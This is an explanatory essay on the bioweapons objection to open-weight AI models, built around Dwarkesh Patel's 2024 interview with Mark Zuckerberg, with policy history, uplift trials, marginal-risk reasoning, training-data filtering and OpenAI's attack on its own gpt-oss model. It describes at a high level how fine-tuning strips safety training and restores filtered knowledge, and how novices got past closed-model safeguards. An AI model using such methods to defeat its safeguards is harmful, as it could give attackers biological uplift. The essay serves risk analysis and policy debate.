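# The bioweapons objection to open-weight Llama models: Dwarkesh Patel's exchange with Mark Zuckerberg

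## The interview and the dispute over open-weight models

On 18 April 2024, Meta released two versions of Llama 3, an AI language model that people could download and run on their own computers. The same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Patel asked how Meta could stop someone from using a downloadable model for laboratory advice on making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg accepted that some people would try, but answered that AI concentrated in too few hands might be as dangerous as AI spread widely. Both concerns are serious, and a developer who reduces one risk may well increase the other.

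Patel's episode, *Mark Zuckerberg*, runs for about 78 minutes and also covers energy supply, custom chips and the emperor Augustus. Zuckerberg said that Meta was releasing Llama 3 that day in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and was still training a 405-billion-parameter version that he hoped to release later in the year. He said the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had released nine months earlier. Because a small model can have abilities that required a much larger one a year before, size is a poor guide to how safe a model is to release openly.

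Patel and Zuckerberg argued about openness in two parts of the interview. At 37:21 Zuckerberg said Meta was "very pro open source" but had not committed to releasing everything, and would hold a model back if some qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. At 41:04 Patel asked what Meta could do about a model that could troubleshoot a user's work with smallpox, since anyone could undo its safety training. Zuckerberg conceded the point at 41:44 and moved on to the danger of one institution having AI far stronger than everyone else's. At 45:49 Patel returned to bioweapons and asked how exactly the existence of open models would prevent such an attack. At 1:10:55 he asked for a written framework naming in advance the findings that would stop a release. Zuckerberg called that "a fair point" and said Meta was concentrating on nearer harms such as fraud and violence.

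Patel, like Zuckerberg, wanted broad access to AI. He introduced the biology question by saying that a future without it would disappoint him. After Zuckerberg explained why widely shared AI might be safer, Patel said he preferred that future, if it worked out, but wanted to know the mechanism.

### What a developer gives away

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a fairly short program uses to turn a user's text into a reply. The weights start at useless values, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model gets good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion such pieces, or tokens. Whatever the model has learned about French, tax law or viruses is in the weights, so anyone who has the file of weights has all of it. At two bytes per weight,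 the 8-billion-parameter version takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to hold a conversation or to work on legal documents. Safety training is a form of fine-tuning in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it refuses such requests in general. But anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model and train the refusals away, which is the basis of Patel's biology question.

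Users of a closed model never get its weights. They send text to servers run by the developer or a partner, and the servers send back an answer. The developer can keep records of what people ask, close a customer's account, fix a fault or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Zuckerberg, like many people, calls this "open source", but programmers use the phrase more strictly, for software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on for any purpose. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training data and the training code, so that an outsider could rebuild the model from scratch. Meta published Llama's weights but not its training data.

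Llama's licence is also not open source in the strict sense, which requires giving everyone the same rights. Zuckerberg described it to Patel as very permissive, with one limit on the largest companies. A cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon that wanted to resell Llama first had to agree to share the revenue with Meta. This limit protects Meta's income but does nothing for safety. It's hard to see how any licence term could do much for safety, because a clause against weapons work will not deter someone prepared to build a weapon.

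The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives another reason not to call these models "open-source". Openness generally makes ordinary software more secure because many people inspect the code and find faults. But users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with very little effort, and nobody can recall it after release.

Once Meta releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, because every download is a complete working copy. Meta can take the file off its own site and release a better version, but it can't reach the copies on other people's machines or the altered versions they have passed on, and it can't see how any of them are used. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) noted that open models run on anyone's hardware, so the original developer can't monitor them for dangerous uses, which a closed provider can do at least in theory.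 Cloud companies that host open-weight models could monitor some of their use, and by April 2024, Zuckerberg said, Meta had deals with basically all the major ones to host Llama 2. But someone who wanted to hide what they were doing would download the weights instead.

So before releasing an open-weight model, the developer has to judge the dangers it could pose for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including dangers from better tools and fine-tuning methods that people invent later.

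### The camps in 2024

Politicians and researchers in the United States were by then arguing over whether the law should limit the release of weights. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes some participants as warning of "extreme risks" from misuse and others as stressing the benefits of open models for research, security and national competitiveness. It cites California's Senate Bill 1047 as its example of a proposal to limit distribution. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse. It did not ban releasing weights, but developers who might be held responsible for other people's use of a model have a good reason not to release it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, Meta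 opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Rivalry between states was another reason given for limiting open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that people in rival countries could learn about model design and training techniques from open models. NTIA noted that labs had already built models of similar ability on Llama 2's design, and that such progress could undercut American export controls on advanced chips. Patel raised the same possibility about China with Zuckerberg, at 53:32. This worry is different from the one about bioweapons, though people often confuse them. Limiting access to Americans and their allies might satisfy someone who fears a Chinese lead, but it wouldn't remove the risk of a bioweapon, which could come from anyone with a copy, wherever they live.

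Companies that release weights and many civil-society groups were on the other side. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, argued in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) that open models benefit public safety, American geopolitical interests, competition and research. Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons. He told Patel that Meta expected to spend tens of billions of dollars on running models, so it would save billions if outsiders found a way to run them 10% more cheaply. He also resented Apple and Google's power to veto features in Meta's phone apps, and didn't want a few closed AI companies to have similar power over developers. These benefits are not evidence about whether a model could help a murderer, though they explain why Meta would hope it couldn't.

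### The NTIA report

President Biden's executive order on AI had asked for a federal view on open weights, and NTIA (2024) published it on 30 July 2024, three months after the interview. NTIA considered restricting the release of weights, actively promoting openness, and a middle option in which the government would keep evaluating the models and build the capacity to respond. It chose the middle option and recommended that the government not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time".

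NTIA based its reasoning on marginal risk. It looked at the specific risks of open weights and set aside the general risks of AI, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Under this approach, a model that can answer a dangerous question counts as a marginal risk only if it adds to what a person could already get from a closed model, a library or a search engine. NTIA admitted that it could not measure this well. Even with a perfect forecast of what future models could do, it wrote, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024).

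The recommendation was therefore more conditional than the headlines suggested. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it, possibly by restricting access to models. It also acknowledged that it had little to offer on future releases. The case for waiting depended on monitoring, most of which the government had yet to build. NTIA wrote that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks from these models.

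A year later the politics had moved further towards openness. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Trump, wrote that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models", and suggested that the new administration opposed export controls on them (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025). His description of 2024 is a little unfair. Some people did want restrictions, but the Biden administration's agency had considered and advised against them the week before the date he meant.

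### American policy in late 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The White House went through the details with technology companies on 4 August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026) that, according to three people familiar with the policy, the vetting would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by US companies. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an exempt model might still face review later if its abilities increased sharply.

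All of this comes from anonymous sources. Outsiders could not check it against the text, because the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If these accounts are right, the framework has little to do with Patel's question, because it covers cybersecurity and leaves out both biological dangers and open-weight models.

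The administration has otherwise said little about open weights. Its national security technology strategy of August 2026 lists 12 subfields of AI, and open weights are not among them, as The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) pointed out. By contrast, an industry letter of 24 July, which Microsoft (2026) hosts, presents open weights as a foundation of American leadership in AI. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

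Congress's concern about open-weight models is mainly about Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees published a report, hosted by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), comparing these models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at public expense. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor as the chairmen's examples of companies using Chinese models. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". A bill that advanced in September also aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). As of mid-October there was no blanket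 ban on the Chinese models, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Replacing Chinese downloadable models with American ones would not address the bioweapons objection.

Export controls are the strongest tool Washington has used on AI so far. They require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners, which works well for things the company still holds. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count of computing steps used as a proxy for ability. The law firm Perkins Coie noted that the rule did not control open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open development outside the system. The gap is real, but as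 Tech Policy Press explains, it exists because nobody can contain the spread of weights once a developer has published them.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two most capable closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The next day, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which no government order could switch off. Z.ai advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare.

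Khawam concludes that export controls can still work on open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one. In November 2026 the Commerce Department formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced, and set new limits on chips for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out these limits. They may slow a Chinese company trying to train the next large open model, but they will do very little about a small group running a model that is already on the internet, since a small model needs only modest hardware.

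A government that wanted to keep dangerous weights from the public would have to act before the developer published them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a version of this, with tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A compulsory scheme might conflict with the US Constitution because, as Vagle observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. The US government has not set up such a scheme, and American companies still decide for themselves whether a model's weights are safe to publish.

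## Can a downloadable model be kept from helping to make a bioweapon?

Patel's example was a smallpox sample that wouldn't grow. He imagined showing a model his Petri dish and having it explain what had gone wrong and what to change, as a biologist might over Slack. People can already look up published laboratory methods, but a beginner whose experiment fails needs someone who knows why experiments fail. A human expert might well ask why the beginner was growing smallpox.

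Patel's objection has four steps:

1. A future model will troubleshoot laboratory work about as well as an expert colleague.
2. The developer relies on safety training to stop the model from doing this for someone who wants to kill people.
3. Anyone who has the weights can undo the safety training.
4. So the protection fails against the people the developer most wants to stop.

Patel said in the same answer that the models of April 2024 were "very far from this" and compared them to Google search. Zuckerberg replied "That's true". He expected most people to use the model as released, but some to try in bad faith to strip out the protections. So neither man disputed the third step. The first step was a forecast, which later evidence can test. The argument also depends on an assumption Patel didn't spell out, that good advice would get an attacker further than they would get without it. On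 the second step, Zuckerberg later suggested that a developer can try not to train certain knowledge into the model at all.

### What the models know

The forecast came true quickly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, has a test called the Virology Capabilities Test that is close to Patel's example. Virologists wrote and checked its questions, which cover practical laboratory work and failed experiments but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model or person must pick every true statement and no false one to score, so guessing hardly helps.

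The virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives their average score as about 22%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that in early 2025, about a year after the interview, OpenAI's closed model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The model faced the same marking as the virologists. That marking is harsh, so an average of 22% doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong in the laboratory.

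Open-weight models have since reached that level too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, compares 13 such models. On the virology questions that need no pictures, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%. Beam scored 52%, and human experts scored 21.1%. Another SecureBio test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, with Beam first. A score of 31% beats the median expert biologist.

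Patel's example involved showing the model a dish, but these results don't test that. Reflection AI didn't run the 172 questions, out of 279 on the virology test, that need images.

Many of the models also answered without any tampering. Reflection AI gave each one 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse under SecureBio's policy for general users. The most cautious model refused 77.1% of them and Beam 64.6%, but ten of the 13 refused 35.9% or fewer. Any substantive answer, even a wrong one, counted as a failure to refuse, so these figures don't measure how useful the answers were. They do suggest that Patel was generous in his second step when he assumed that a developer would at least train the model to refuse and that an attacker would have to do some work to undo that training.

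### From good answers to uplift

Patel's worry involves a person who has to ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. The studies available when he raised it had hardly examined this. RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI both published work on the subject in 2024, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classes it with studies of planning on paper and finding information.

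Hong and colleagues tested the question in a real laboratory, in a trial run by the research group Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. 76 people were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants any biology. They were given a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included things they didn't need, and they had 39 four-hour sessions to work out how to do the tasks.

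Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks, as did four of the 77 with models, so there was no sign of an advantage on that measure. The people with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a model makes success less likely) to 2.62.

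The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so someone who succeeded in it would still be far from having a weapon.

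Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, got a much more alarming result at about the same time with many of the same models. Their novices answered hard biology questions and did design tasks at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one condition. With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices with models scored higher than the virologists, at 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models.

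The two studies measured different things. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had to produce answers, and since the models alone often beat the novices using them, a novice could do well by copying. Experts had also written the questions in the right technical language and included the relevant facts. In the Active Site laboratory trial, beginners had to notice what was relevant and describe it themselves, and a mistake on one day could spoil the next week's work. Patel imagined a user showing the model a Petri dish, but 40% of the people with models in the trial never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

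Tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people get only by doing it, is probably part of the explanation, but the trial itself gives reason to doubt how much it matters. More than half of the beginners with only the internet managed to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from SecureBio scientists' own laboratory experience that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

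The models' mistakes were another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so if bad advice was much of the problem, the Active Site result will soon be out of date. Only another laboratory trial could show whether newer models help novices more, because better advice doesn't guarantee better lab work.

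Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Presumably they expected the risk to rise by less than the uplift because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

### Marginal risk

Even if a model provides real uplift, releasing it may not add to the danger, which is why NTIA looked at marginal risk. In 2025, OpenAI applied a very similar test, called differential harm, to its own open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) defines differential harm as "the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies".

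Reflection AI used marginal risk to justify releasing Beam, and ran a small trial to measure that risk. Twenty people without science or technical backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed and described. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that people could already download. An expert graded the plans, and nobody carried them out. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, almost entirely because one Kimi user scored 56.

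The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift. It had no group working without a model, so it could only compare the two models with each other, and with ten people per group, it could rule out only a very large difference. The person who scored 56 also deserves more attention than the word "outlier" suggests. A bioweapons attack takes only one capable person, so the best result in a group may be a better guide to the danger than the average.

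Marginal risk seems to me the right way to judge a single release, since withholding Beam would not protect anyone from Kimi K3. It works less well for a long series of releases, because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten successive releases each make an attack 10% more likely. Each increase looks small, but after the tenth an attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. Beam got the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen test and still passed, because the others were close behind.

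The choice of baseline also matters. Zhang and colleagues' novices used closed models, and 89.6% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. A developer of open weights can therefore fairly point out that closed models' safeguards fail too. But a closed model's developer can still fix its safeguards, which weakens this as a justification for releasing open weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

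Zuckerberg's other suggestion is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker must teach it to the model from scratch. This is more promising than safety training, which leaves the knowledge in the model for an attacker to uncover.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The stricter filter removed every document containing two or more suspicious terms, which was 8 to 9% of the documents. In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of these flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

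The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge. On the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best protections developers can add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke one of those protections but had no effect on the filtered models.

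Filtering failed when the attacker supplied a passage containing the missing information, because the filtered model could still read and use it. One of the added protections helped against this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right text can read it without a model. One result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this. On a virus-design task where every novice received the key scientific paper, those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. The evidence isn't strong, because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. Also, people in Patel's position, with a failed sample, may not know which paper they need.

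Filtering may fail to answer Patel for a more basic reason. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether models knew particular facts, but working out why a sample didn't grow probably depends a good deal on ordinary knowledge of cells and viruses, which a developer would want to keep for medicine. The team's models were also far weaker than the leading ones, and the researchers accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of fine-tuning. They put more hope in the difficulty of collecting good training material. The fairly harmless test materials they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

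Later work has made filtering look stronger, though mostly on small models and with medicine standing in for weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology. It also found that filtering works better as models grow. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered data. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

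Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, whose developers left out many viral proteins. Earlier research had not established how well such filtering resists tampering in these models.

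Developers of general open-weight models have been less thorough. Reflection AI says it filtered Beam's training data for duplicates, personal information and not-safe-for-work material, and that it will add filters for specific harms later. So Beam, which scored highest on the pathogen test, seems to have been trained without a filter designed for biology.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also find out before release what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI first tried this for a downloadable model in 2025, with gpt-oss-120b. Most developers had tested how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests, which is a poor guide to what someone could do by altering it. Wallace and colleagues instead played the attacker, which they assumed to be a skilled team with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing,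 then used OpenAI's best methods to make it as good as possible at risky biology, with access to web browsing.

The altered model became very good at answering written questions, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It usually did slightly better than other open-weight models, but that comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues hadn't given those models the same treatment.

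OpenAI's release threshold was a level it calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model fell below this level. OpenAI then released the weights. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" as well, so a model with that score can still count as safe enough to release.

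The study also suggests that light filtering does little. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut, and found little difference in biology. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, had tried to remove every relevant document.

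This kind of test is a better response to Patel's objection than a count of refusals, because the attacker in it has everything Patel was worried about. But it only covers the methods that OpenAI had in August 2025, and attackers can use newer ones.

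## Zuckerberg's defence and whether it holds for biology

Zuckerberg's defence of open weights relies more on the rest of the world's ability to protect itself than on the safety of any one model. He thinks that if many people have capable AI, those trying to stop an attack will usually have more of it than the attacker.

### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg defended open weights by telling Patel that it would be bad for one institution to have AI far more powerful than everyone else's. This worried him more than the risk of an AI system itself doing something bad. He had in mind a hostile government or an untrustworthy company. Patel asked whether he meant that such an actor could overthrow the US government. Zuckerberg replied, "Or just cause a lot of mayhem."

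His example came from computer security. Most software contains faults that nobody has found yet. A hacker who travelled back a year or two, knowing every fault found in the meantime, could break into almost anything, because nobody would have fixed those faults. An AI that was very good at finding faults would give its owner much the same advantage.

Zuckerberg would manage the risk the way programmers already maintain open-source software. When someone fixes a fault in a program that banks, hospitals and governments use, they can all install the fix. If they also have capable AI, they can find faults in their own systems before an attacker does. Attackers will have AI too, but Zuckerberg expects a weaker AI to succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one.

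That last step doesn't explain why the defender's AI would be stronger if the best model is one that anybody, including the attacker, can download. Zuckerberg answered this in July 2024 in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published alongside a new generation of Llama models. As TIME reported, he argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. A bank could run thousands of copies of a model to search its systems for faults, while a lone criminal could run only a few.

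This argument works well for software. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg pointed out that companies dealing with security incidents, such as the model-hosting site Hugging Face, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. He also applied the idea to the courts, arguing that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

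Zuckerberg's case for openness began with a fear of unequal power, but his letter relies on unequal computing power to deal with criminals. Governments that can out-compute terrorists can do the same to their own citizens. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

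Critics have also questioned whether a monopoly is the only alternative. In the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, Zuckerberg called the balance of power the foundation of safety and asked whether a few institutions or everyone would have superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that the real alternative is regulation by elected governments. Wroe also doubted that the balance would be stable, because Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable arrangement between two nuclear powers and Zuckerberg's plan has 8.3 billion players. He added that a lot of damage could happen before any balance emerged.

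### Patel's question about bioweapons

Patel asked Zuckerberg how open models would stop someone with a bioweapon, and suggested a possible answer himself, that the rest of the world would use its AI to develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg went back to software security instead. Patel then asked, "What if bioweapons aren't like that?"

"I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg said. He agreed that it made sense to worry about bioweapons and mentioned leaving some knowledge out of training. He added that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if there was no other AI to balance them and understand the threat. He didn't explain what such an AI would do about a virus that was already spreading.

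Part of his confidence came from running social networks. He told Patel that Meta had fought misinformation and election interference by building AI systems that improved faster than its opponents' systems, and that it was winning that arms race for now. But Meta can see and delete what people post publicly on its own networks, while nobody can monitor or control the world's laboratories to the same degree.

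The underlying question is whether making a technology widely available helps attackers or defenders more, which is called the offence-defence balance. The answer can differ between fields, even for the same AI model. Software and disease differ in at least three ways that matter here.

One difference is the speed of repair. A programmer can write a fix in an afternoon and send it to millions of computers that night. Many of those computers will go unpatched for months, but a vaccine is much slower still. AI may shorten the search for a candidate vaccine, but someone still has to test it in people, wait for their immune systems to respond, manufacture it and administer it. A government with far more computing power than the attacker can't speed up the immune response in proportion.

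Defence also costs much more in biology, because every dose of vaccine needs a vial, refrigeration and a nurse, while a software patch can be copied for almost nothing. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would stop whole classes of attack, but there is no similar prospect of proving that a human body is secure against every virus.

In biology, fewer attackers also need to succeed to cause great harm. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts. If 1,000 criminals try to rob banks online, about ten get through, and the banks absorb the loss. If 1,000 people try to release a contagious virus, the ten who succeed could cause ten epidemics, and even one might be a catastrophe. A computer worm can also spread by itself, but its victims can usually wipe the machine and restore a backup. Andrea Miotti, director of the campaign group Control AI,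 made the same objection to the 2024 letter, telling TIME that attackers need to get lucky only once, while defenders need to get lucky every time. Miotti added that a virus can kill in days, while getting a treatment to people can take years.

To illustrate how much speed matters, suppose that an outbreak doubles every five days and nothing slows it down. In 100 days it doubles 20 times, so one case becomes 2^20, or about a million. One hundred days is the international target for producing a vaccine against a new pandemic disease. That target is ambitious, since the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to its first authorisation.

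The calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real outbreak. People stay at home, health services isolate cases, and fewer people remain who haven't had the virus. If those measures stretched the doubling time to ten days, the outbreak would grow about a thousand-fold in 100 days instead of a million-fold, so slowing an outbreak is well worth doing even if nobody can stop it. Vaccines already exist for some diseases. Governments keep stocks of smallpox vaccine, which makes Patel's example one of the easier cases for a defender.

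Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. The 100 days begin when somebody recognises the threat, and by then the outbreak may have been growing for weeks. They end when a vaccine is ready to be made in quantity, and most people would still have to wait for a dose. An attacker could also release a virus in several places at once.

None of this proves that attackers have the advantage in biology. Making a working weapon is hard, as the laboratory trial of beginners suggested, and that difficulty protects people in a way that has no close parallel in software. But this protection differs from the one Zuckerberg described because it depends on attackers failing, and better models may weaken it.

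### What Zuckerberg added in 2026

Zuckerberg gave a fuller answer on biology in the August 2026 essay. He wrote that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it offers less money than cybercrime. He wanted governments to focus on controlling physical materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to help society develop cures and vaccines faster. He also said that AI companies should keep working to reduce the risk in their models, and that he would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

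Wroe argued in Open Forum that Zuckerberg had exempted biological threats from the balance-of-power strategy, and that if the most dangerous use needs an exemption, the strategy can't be very reliable for cyberattacks either. Wroe was responding to Zuckerberg's publicity in July. The August essay doesn't quite make that exemption, because it treats bioterrorism as another case in which society must give defenders more resources than attackers. But the measures it proposes for biology are quite different from those for software. It recommends giving people cybersecurity tools to protect their own systems, but it doesn't suggest that they could protect themselves from a biological virus by downloading a model.

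Misuse has been rare, and Zuckerberg is right that there are few precedents to learn from. But a short record without disasters is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a year, which most people would consider far too high, there would still be about a 74% chance of going 30 years without one (0.99^30).

The more important question is why misuse has been rare, because better advice could change a great deal if some people have wanted to cause an epidemic but lacked the skill, and wouldn't change much if hardly anyone wants to. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wasn't seeking profit, had the wish but lacked the skill. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and failed despite having money and trained scientists, which shows how difficult the work was. It then turned to nerve gas.

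The essay also discusses biological and chemical risks together and refers mostly to "harmful compounds". A chemical weapon can kill people where someone releases it, but it doesn't replicate and spread to other cities, so the history of chemical attacks is a poor guide to the largest biological ones.

Zuckerberg is probably right about cures in the long run. He wants regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration to streamline the testing and approval of treatments, which would help with the slowest part of the process. This is more relevant to Patel's question than anything Zuckerberg said about vaccines in 2024. But anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of its release, while faster trials and extra factories may take years to arrive, so they would do little to protect people in the meantime.

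### Controlling the materials

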